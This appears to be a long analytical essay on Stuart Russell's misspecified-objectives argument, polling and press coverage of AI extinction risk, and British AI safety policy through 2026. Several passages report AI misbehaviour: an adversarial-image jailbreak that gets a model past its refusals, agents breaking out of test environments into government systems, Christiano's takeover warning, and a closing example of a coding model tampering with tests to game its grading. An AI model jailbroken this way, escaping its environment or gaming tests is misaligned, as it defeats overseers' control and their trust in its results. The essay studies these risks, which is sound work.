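Russell said in the Forum interview that polarisation was probably a by-product, and he was willing to believe that the platforms had not intended it. But once an algorithm earns billions, he said, the company comes under pressure not to change it, whether or not anyone decides this consciously. On this view, the harm began with misspecification and continues because the algorithm is profitable.

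A public broadcaster with no advertisers could help separate the two explanations. If company greed is the whole problem, the broadcaster's recommender system should be fairly safe. If Russell is right, a broadcaster that judged its system by clicks could cause the same harm by accident. The profit motive may also explain less than it seems to, since Piccardi and his colleagues reduced hostile posts without a detectable loss of engagement. But a loss too small for their study to detect could still matter to a large company.

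Gauthier and colleagues found in their experiment that X's algorithm promoted conservative content while Elon Musk owned the platform. Musk may have wanted the feed to favour one side, in which case it had the objective its owner chose. But an earlier study had found the same tilt in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

Even in Russell's account, the resistance to correcting the software came from people who were making money from it and could have changed it, not from the software itself. Social media is therefore a good example of a harmful objective surviving inside an organisation, but not of a machine that prevents people from switching it off, like the one in Russell's coffee story.

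### What people learned from the example

The social media example illustrated part of the misspecification argument well. A reader of the New Statesman's review could understand how software might do harm by succeeding at its task, without being conscious or malicious. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* used social media to explain "fixed but misspecified objectives" and warned that more powerful systems could do much worse. In the Forum interview, Russell called it something of a paradox that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome", because software that understood human psychology could manipulate people more effectively.

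But the example also drew attention to a different problem. Senators could demand accountability from platforms, and European legislators could classify recommender systems as high risk, without considering whether people might lose control of AGI. Dubhashi and Lappin used social media to argue that people should worry about companies instead. This was a reasonable response to the harms they described, and Russell wanted regulation too, but it did not address his larger warning.

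Russell also tied a general argument to a disputed claim about fascism and NATO. A reader who saw the Axios headline might have concluded that the argument had failed, although misspecified objectives could be dangerous even if Facebook had never polarised anyone. A safer example would have been the finding that Twitter's system chose political tweets its users liked less. It is much less dramatic, but researchers have measured it, and it shows the same gap between what a company measures and what people want.

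By the end of 2023, social media was also less similar to the newest AI. In his December statement, Russell called recommender systems an early example of the King Midas problem, but thought the situation with language models was worse. Developers trained those models to imitate people, he wrote, and could not tell what goals the models had acquired in training. Engineers can look up a feed's objective and change it if it turns out to be wrong.

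## Press coverage and public opinion before and after ChatGPT

Russell's account of recommender systems reached people who read a long interview or listened to a whole lecture, but many more learned about AI from ordinary news. Researchers studying that news have counted articles about risk, and sometimes separated distant risks from immediate ones, but they have rarely recorded whether an article explained the danger of a badly chosen objective. Pollsters have asked people how much AI worries them, but hardly ever why. It is therefore easier to measure the spread of alarm about AI than the spread of Russell's argument about objectives.

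### What newspapers printed

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 between them and classified the main argument of each. Short-term risks were concrete problems in the present, such as racial bias in police face recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

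Eleven of the 74 articles, or 15 per cent, were mainly about long-term risk. Another 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 had no central argument about risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the articles, but none of the 11 on long-term risk. Computer scientists wrote none of those 11 either, and one mathematician wrote four. Russell's standing as an AI textbook author had made the subject respectable in Britain, whereas coverage of long-term risk in Sweden depended on a few people from other disciplines.

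The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Warnings about short-term risk increased most, while warnings about long-term risk increased more modestly. In February 2023 one writer accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Ord had used the same image, but it is so common that the writer may not have read him.

These are small numbers from one country, and opinion pages show what contributors wanted to argue rather than what reporters covered. The coders also divided the articles among themselves, so it is hard to know how often they would have agreed.

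Bruinsma and colleagues also summarise Nguyen's research on English-language news from 2010 into the early 2020s, mostly in American outlets. Nguyen found that 47 per cent of articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned risks. The four risk categories were cybercrime and cyberwar, disinformation, surveillance, and biased data, so articles about losing control of AI had no category of their own. Mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021, when Ord and Christian were publishing and Russell was lecturing. Coverage of loss of control could still have grown, but the fall does not support the idea that the books made journalists more worried about AI in general.

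Events seem to have mattered more. Another study that Bruinsma's team reviewed, by Xian and colleagues, found that news about generative AI came in bursts around major releases and policy debates. British and Australian outlets gave more attention to regulation and security, while American outlets gave more to business. Dandurand and colleagues argued that mainstream Canadian outlets avoided controversies about AI because they treated the industry as a national project.

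*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. This is compatible with the Swedish result, because extinction can dominate the most alarming stories and still account for a small share of all coverage.

### British opinion, 2016 to 2023

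The best evidence on whether the books and lectures alarmed the public is a repeated YouGov poll in Britain, which asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2023). In 2016, 5 per cent chose "robots/artificial intelligence". In February 2022, after all three books had been published and two months after the Reith Lectures, 7 per cent did. By May 2023 the figure was 17 per cent, and AI was the only danger on the list whose share had risen.

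The two-point rise could hide a real effect on readers and listeners. Suppose one adult in 20 heard the lectures, and Russell persuaded one listener in ten to add AI to their list. The national figure would rise by half a point, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. The question also measures worry about AI relative to other dangers, so during a pandemic, someone who had become more worried about AI might still have ranked it fourth.

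Before ChatGPT, opinion had shifted more on another question. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in early 2022, and then to 64 per cent in 2023. The books may have contributed to the earlier rise, but most Britons had probably never heard of Ord, and Covid-19 had given people a reason to want plans for every kind of disaster.

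Even in 2023, far more people chose nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent) than AI as likely causes of extinction. The share who expected humanity to die out in their own lifetime had not grown. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17 per cent thought of an apocalypse and 52 per cent of everyday matters such as jobs.

### American answers and how pollsters worded the questions

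In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A smaller survey by YouGov (2023) in November found 43 per cent. YouGov (2025) found 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June, with a margin of error of about four points. Concern therefore showed no lasting increase over two years of heavy publicity.

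After that, opinion divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives.

Another American poll, from September 2026, found a much higher figure. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure 15 months earlier was 43 per cent, but the polls differed in wording and sampling, so the 30-point gap does not show how much concern changed. It is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Quinnipiac also telephones random numbers, whereas YouGov draws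 on people who have volunteered for its panel. Some of the difference may be real, since Quinnipiac carried out its poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

In both questions, "concerned" can mean that a person thinks extinction is likely or that they think it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance at one in 1,000 could reasonably say they were very concerned.

To account for differences in wording, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluding any that relied on volunteers. The answers depended heavily on the options offered. When the Pew Research Center let people say that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37 per cent did. But in every survey, more people were negative than positive. In Pew's, conducted in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9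 per cent were more excited than concerned.

When Pew first asked this in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, worried Americans already outnumbered enthusiastic ones by about two to one. The comparison is not exact, because in 2021 Pew described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have made people think of something fairly harmless. Neither version of the question mentions extinction, so the change could entirely reflect worries about jobs or schools.

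The same caution applies to a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, which is close to Russell's subject, but about as many said the same of protecting workers.

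*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news story about the poll, said that the risk of powerful models evading human control and hurting humanity was "once the stuff of science fiction" and had become a more pressing concern. British officials had made a similar remark about science fiction in 2021. By 2026 a news agency could mention the danger in passing, as something its readers would recognise, without explaining what would lead a machine to evade control.

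Quinnipiac's poll came closest to asking about causes. Fifty-two per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Russell's argument does not fit easily into either answer, because a company that tells its software to maximise clicks can do harm without meaning to, even if the software has not escaped its control. To learn whether the public had absorbed the argument, a pollster would have to describe such a case and ask people what had gone wrong.

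### Whether a book talk changes minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who had encountered a book's argument directly, a group too small for national surveys to capture. They were the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

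About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of only one range, because participants chose from seven broad ranges. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

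| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments had persuaded people new to them. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The experts' result amounts to two people changing their minds.

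Kestin and Soares had no control group. People can change their answer just because they are asked the same question twice, and some may have felt they ought to agree more after hearing the speaker. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, their average estimate was already about three times the 16.2 per cent average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin openly acknowledge most of these problems.

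If the effect is real, Russell may have persuaded many of his listeners in 2021, when more people were new to the subject. The British figures could still have stayed flat if those listeners were a small part of the population. But Soares argues for a much starker conclusion than Russell did, so we can infer little about the Reith Lectures from the size of the shift.

People may also change their estimate of the risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to see how the issue involves them. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This may help explain why journalists preferred Russell's remarks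 about social media to his cancer machine example.

### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study biased or unreliable software would regard greater public worry about extinction as a bad outcome. Their objection is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, from August 2022, one interviewee praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The interviewee said the stories made superintelligence easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a blunter 2023 *Nature* editorial, which held that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

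*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes in detail, without endorsing it, the argument that concern about extinction diverts resources from present harms. Money, researchers and regulators' time are limited, the argument goes, and people worried about extinction may win more of them than their evidence justifies because they are well organised, recruit students and get sympathisers into influential posts. That leaves less for people whom software already treats unfairly, often members of minorities. AI companies benefit because a danger from future machines does not oblige them to change the products they sell today.

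This objection is hard to dismiss because it can be right even if the existential risk is real. It requires only that governments neglect a more certain harm to discuss a less certain one. The history of *Future Proof* also fits part of the description, since a small network of institutes and donors with the same concern produced the report and took it to ministers. But Bristow and her co-authors point out that the two camps both distrust companies' promises and support many of the same rules.

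Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the objection holds for individuals. In three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants, they showed some people five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

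The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the objection is right, the headlines should also have made people less worried about present harms.

| Belief about present harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the last and largest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | +0.12 on a 5-point scale, not significant |
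| They would have a large impact | −0.42 on a 10-point scale, narrowly not significant | +0.11 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
| They are likely in the next ten years | +0.36 on a 10-point scale, not significant | +0.07 on a 10-point scale, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would have looked significant at the 5 per cent level, so the table uses their correction for multiple tests. The fall of 0.42 is the kind of result that would fit the objection, and it narrowly missed the corrected threshold. Three weeks later, a larger experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

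The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

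Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took up that wider question. They reconstructed the objection as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects, each of which draws attention away from present harms:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
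- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk causes any of these. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about regulation, and they did it by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

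These replies are strongest on causes and weaker on whether present harms have lost attention, because examples of politicians dealing with deepfakes do not show how much more they would have done otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about losing control of AI. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

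### What distraction would look like in policy

A department can neglect a problem without cutting anything. Suppose it has ten officials investigating biased hiring software and plans to recruit five more, but ministers read about existential risk and spend the money on five officials to study loss of control. The original ten are still at work, and a minister can truthfully say that the department takes bias seriously, but five fewer people are working on bias than planned. If concern about existential risk had instead led the Treasury to provide new money, and the new officials had also tested existing software, victims of bias would have benefited.

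Opinion surveys and counts of newspaper articles cannot distinguish between these cases. A researcher would need to compare earlier budgets, staffing plans and draft laws with what the government eventually did. Clear evidence of distraction would be a regulator moving investigators off present harms, or a legislature replacing a bill covering existing products with one that applied only to more powerful future systems.

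There is little sign of this in Britain before 2023. Ministers had not promised the money Ord and his colleagues requested, and they had steered regulators away from hypothetical risks. Even if they had agreed to track progress in AI and hire more technical experts, as *Future Proof* recommended, the same staff could also have helped deal with biased software.

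## The 2023 surge and what lasted to 2026

In 2021 ministers responded to *Future Proof* by promising to monitor and evaluate. By the end of 2023 they had committed £100 million to a body that tests advanced AI and hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4, but none of the leading companies stopped. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), lists Russell, Elon Musk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth among the signatories.

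A week later the government published its overdue white paper. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They soon announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to give Britain its own capabilities and get businesses to adopt reliable models.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three company heads had met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and suggested that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced one in June. His government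 also put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce and focused it on safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risk, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first government body of its kind.

The statement gave no reason why AI might cause extinction, so people worried about terrorists and people worried about badly chosen objectives could both sign it. The Bletchley Declaration went a little further. Governments warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and blamed these partly on how little anyone understood about what the models could do. Britain's 2021 strategy had mentioned "non-aligned" AGI without giving a cause. The declaration gave this one, but did not blame badly chosen objectives.

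### Why Britain moved first

Lady Featherstone gave the simplest explanation at a Lords hearing that September. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she agreed with Russell that the pause letter had woken governments up, and added that ChatGPT had woken "us commoners". The dates support her, since British ministers had acknowledged AGI in 2021 and still thought regulation premature in March 2023. Between March and June, the people building the most advanced models began telling the prime minister that their products might be dangerous, while nothing about the books or the think tanks changed.

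Every government had seen the same models and letters, though, and only Britain called a summit. Some of its reasons had little to do with Ord or Russell. DeepMind was in London, Sunak had many contacts in Silicon Valley, and his government wanted economic growth and a larger role abroad after Brexit. In 2018, a Lords committee had already proposed a summit on AI ethics. The government modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's vaccine taskforce, and its head of safety had worked on the government's Covid-19 taskforce, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*.

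The earlier work on AI risk probably influenced the content of Britain's response more than its timing. An institute announced by a prime minister still needs people who know how to test whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon. In 2023 few people had thought about this for long, and many of them had spent time at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes behind *Future Proof*. However, a country could set up an institute without a report like *Future Proof*, as the United States did at about the same time. Ritchie and colleagues' history also needs some care as evidence, because co-author Markus Anderljung took part in the events it describes.

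### Where the writers of 2021 went

Anderljung, Jade Leung and Jess Whittlestone had written the AI section of *Future Proof*, which asked the government to recruit technical experts. Leung became perhaps the most influential of those experts. She had helped to found GovAI in Oxford, and she left OpenAI to join the government in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). She became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to Sunak's Labour successor, Keir Starmer, reporting directly to him, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 for personal reasons, but stayed on as AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading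 role in establishing the institute.

Whittlestone moved from Cambridge to CLTR in March 2022 as head of AI policy and one of its first two hires beyond the founders. CLTR then worked with CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, on *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers. Anderljung stayed at GovAI and has also advised on AI regulation while on secondment to the Cabinet Office.

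In July 2023 all three joined colleagues from universities and AI companies in publishing *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that features in GovAI's profiles *Jade Leung* and *Jess Whittlestone*. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models whose abilities might threaten public safety. Two months later the government renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The name may have come from the paper, but companies, researchers and officials were all picking up the word from one another. Downing Street had already spoken of "frontier systems" in June, when it announced the summit, and four American companies founded a Frontier Model Forum in July.

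The new term changed the subject slightly. In 2021 Whittlestone and her co-authors had warned about human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values", whereas a frontier model is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its objectives. Officials found capabilities much easier to work with, because they can test whether a model can break into a computer. In the earlier example of the company that maximises clicks, such a test would show that the machine can find option C, with its 60 units of harm, but not whether it would choose it.

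### What Russell told the Lords

Russell gave evidence to the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 15 June 2023 and hardly mentioned misspecified objectives. As in his Reith Lecture on weapons, he was worried about machines that do what their owners want. He spent much of his time on the British definition of an autonomous weapon, which he thought was too narrow. *Future Proof* made the same criticism. He said the definition described "the empty set", so Britain's promise never to use autonomous weapons ruled out only weapons that might never exist.

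Russell departed from the argument in *Human Compatible* in one remark about language models. He thought it quite likely that nobody would ever control such models properly, because they come from an "essentially impenetrable training process." Their makers can only punish bad answers and hope that the model stops giving them. The book's argument concerns designers who write down the wrong objective, but the designers of a language model never write down most of what they want.

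When Russell spoke to the Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September, the subject was now language models themselves. He still argued that the risk of extinction came mainly from the objectives AI systems pursue, and repeated his warning about a machine that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also extended his claim about social media, saying that systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until there was a nuclear war that nobody could explain. Lord Griffiths said this had frightened the life out of him. Russell offered no evidence that chatbots were shifting opinion in this way.

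He then gave an example of how badly the old argument fitted the new machines. He had spent many days that year helping national delegations to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agree on a one-sentence definition of AI, which the EU planned to adopt in its AI Act. The existing definition covered only systems with objectives that humans had defined, so, he pointed out, it excluded ChatGPT. Officials had in effect written Russell's standard model into an international agreement just as the industry was moving away from it. In November the OECD changed the text to cover "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU followed. Russell was only one of several people in those discussions. The new wording is a rare case of a legal text that allows for a machine having goals nobody gave it.

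In his December statement to American senators, Russell suggested that language models could acquire implicit objectives by learning to imitate people. People write to make a sale, get a pay rise or win an argument, so a model that becomes very good at producing their writing may pick up some of those aims. This does no harm when the model is drafting a letter for someone who wants a pay rise, but it would be a problem if the model began to pursue such aims for itself. In June he had mentioned a chatbot that spent 20 minutes urging someone to leave their spouse and marry it, an objective its makers had not chosen.

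This version answers Yann LeCun's reply that designers can add a missing term to the objective when something goes wrong, because there is no written list of goals to correct. But it is harder to demonstrate. With a fixed objective, anyone can work out on paper which option the machine will choose. Nobody could show in 2023 that imitation produces lasting goals rather than copied phrases, and a chatbot that proposes marriage may just be continuing the conversation in the style of a romantic novel.

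Russell broadly agreed with Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, who put existing models in the category of limited risk. Russell did not claim that these models could cause a catastrophe, and he thought they lacked long-term planning. DeepMind's AlphaGo can look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but a robot sends commands to its motors 1,000 times a second, so planning 70 steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan in layers. For example, they first decide to attend a committee hearing and later work out which foot to move. Russell said that machines that learned to do this would be far more useful and far more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare.

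He advised peers that a model should be barred from release, or immediately recalled, if it copied itself, broke into other computers, disclosed national secrets or helped terrorists make biological weapons. This advice did not depend on a theory of objectives. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must prove that its design will almost never fail. His research group had shown how far developers were from such proof. It made invisible changes to a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and a model given the altered image would answer any question, including those its makers had trained it to refuse.

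A regulator could enforce such rules without knowing why a model misbehaves, which makes them more practical than asking companies to redesign AI around uncertainty about human preferences. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group preferred a milder approach and recommended implementing the white paper first. His firm was seeing little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it handled.

### Complaints about a small network

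As the summit approached, journalists began to ask who was advising the government. Laurie Clarke reported in Politico in September 2023 that people with ties to effective altruism and to AI companies had helped shift the focus of Sunak's government towards existential risk. A month later, also in Politico, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had co-written the article from which *Future Proof* took its three kinds of risk.

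Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described a community that sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and whose members then spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. On this view, officials who consult a think tank, an Oxford institute and an expert from an AI company may mistake one community's opinion for three independent ones. Leung had worked in all three settings before entering government.

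Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its donors do not choose its fellows. That answers the charge that a donor was giving orders, but not the worry that people from the same background tend to agree without being told to. Whittlestone seems to have taken the problem seriously, at least with regard to companies. TIME described her as aware that many people in AI safety work in the industry, which exposes them to conflicts of interest.

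Later events don't look much like a takeover. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a senior post in its parent department, and a former head of AI at GCHQ became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the job went in August 2026 to Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser and technology founder who had helped set up the institute. More importantly, the network did not get the laws it wanted. CLTR complained in 2024 that ministers were moving too slowly, and in 2025 Ritchie and colleagues were still proposing a regulator for the most advanced AI.

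Companies arguably had better access to the government. Their chief executives met the prime minister weeks before he announced the summit they had recommended. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later praised AISI for moving as fast as a startup. His praise is good evidence that the institute is competent, but AISI cannot block a company's products, and companies might be less pleased with it if it could.

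### What became of the recommendations

More of the proposals in *Future Proof* were adopted than seemed likely in 2021, especially those that did not depend on the misspecification argument.

| Recommendation of 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | AISI does this on a much larger scale, but relies on companies' cooperation |
| Bring technical experts into government | AISI has more than 100 |
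| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Ministers promise human control, not the absence of AI |
| Stress-test systems throughout their lifetimes | AISI tests leading models, but no law requires developers to let it |
| Change the definition of autonomous weapons | Ministers declined to adopt an official definition |
| Provide computing power for research | Researchers can use public supercomputers, including one in Bristol |
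| Fund alignment research | AISI launched an international fund in 2025 |

The first two proposals would have cost £2.1 million a year, so AISI's initial £100 million would have paid for both for 47 years. The figure for its experts comes from *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The link with 2021 is unusually direct here because Leung both made the proposal and helped to carry it out, though it would not have been funded without ChatGPT.

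In July 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. This is stronger than the Ministry of Defence's promise of political control, because it covers the warnings that reach a prime minister as well as the order to fire, though it still permits AI in the system. Ministers have been vaguer about autonomous weapons. In its 2024 reply to the Lords weapons committee, the government refused to adopt any official definition of them. Russell's complaint about the empty set therefore no longer applies, but it is unclear which weapons Britain has renounced.

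The Bristol supercomputer, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million, more than six years' worth of the computing fund that Haydn Belfield had proposed. Successive governments justified such spending mostly by its benefits to science and the economy, so Belfield's influence on it was probably slight. The request for alignment research, however, did depend on the misspecification argument. AISI's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was much less than the spending on supercomputers, but the British state had begun paying people to work on the problem Russell had described.

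### A new name and a missing law

In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have wanted to match the language of the new Trump administration, and they consider the institute's basic objectives unchanged. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, instead calls the change a sharp turn. She argues that security means protection against malicious people, while safety also covers unintended harm. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and had dropped references to unequal outcomes.

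They disagree partly because they care about different parts of the institute's work. The institute kept testing for dangerous abilities, which is Anderljung's subject, but dropped its work on bias and discrimination, which matters most to Rachovitsa. Critics who say that existential risk distracts from present harms could cite this as an example, although Washington politics explain it at least as well. A strict definition of security would also exclude misspecified objectives, since nobody intends the harm they cause, but the institute started its alignment fund five months after the name change.

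Britain kept delaying legislation on AI. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the promise in softer terms, but no bill followed. In January 2025 Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", and Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have feared losing American investment.

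While it waited, CLTR tried to influence the bill by publishing *Preparing for AI security incidents* at the end of September 2025. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises CLTR's proposals, which included a duty on companies to report serious incidents and emergency powers for ministers to demand information, direct companies' actions and restrict access to their models. As in 2021, the think tank appealed to the memory of Covid-19. TIME wrote that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might adopt the plan.

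Such powers would help if criminals were using a commercial model to attack British hospitals, because ministers could order the company to cut them off. They would do much less against software that had copied itself to servers abroad, or against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The powers don't depend on any view about why a model is causing harm. CLTR was proposing a way for ministers to respond to emergencies, while Russell's argument was about how people design AI systems.

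In 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of test environments and got into government systems, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Russell had wanted AI systems recalled immediately for several offences, including breaking into other computers. The committee reported in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that companies can refuse to cooperate.

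Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer that summer, gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table and set up a taskforce under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented this as putting AI at the centre of government for the first time. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers still could not agree how far new rules should go or which risks they should address. Four days later, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would look at using a cyber security bill to deal with loss of control, and at how operators could report serious incidents and near misses.

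UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* shows that CLTR had been asking for incident reporting since before its 2025 report. The timing and the similarity of the proposals are consistent with CLTR having influenced ministers, but after a summer of real incidents ministers had little need for a think tank to suggest the idea. The Cabinet Office described loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Like the 2021 strategy, this showed that the government took the danger seriously but did not explain why a machine might try to evade oversight.

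By the end of November, Burnham was telling MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" at which it could do significant harm. He had just received a letter from AISI, and a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) reports that Burnham wanted major safeguards in place before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

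### The argument in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and advised the British taskforce in 2023. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'*, an article in Forbes Australia that month. His reason, according to the article, was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Much of the earlier coverage of AI risk had left this reason out.

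An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A company trains a machine to write software and rewards it whenever the software passes certain tests. Honest work passes 70 per cent of the time. The machine can also tamper with the tests, which works unless the graders notice, as they do 20 per cent of the time. Training therefore reinforces tampering, because it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, more often than honest work.

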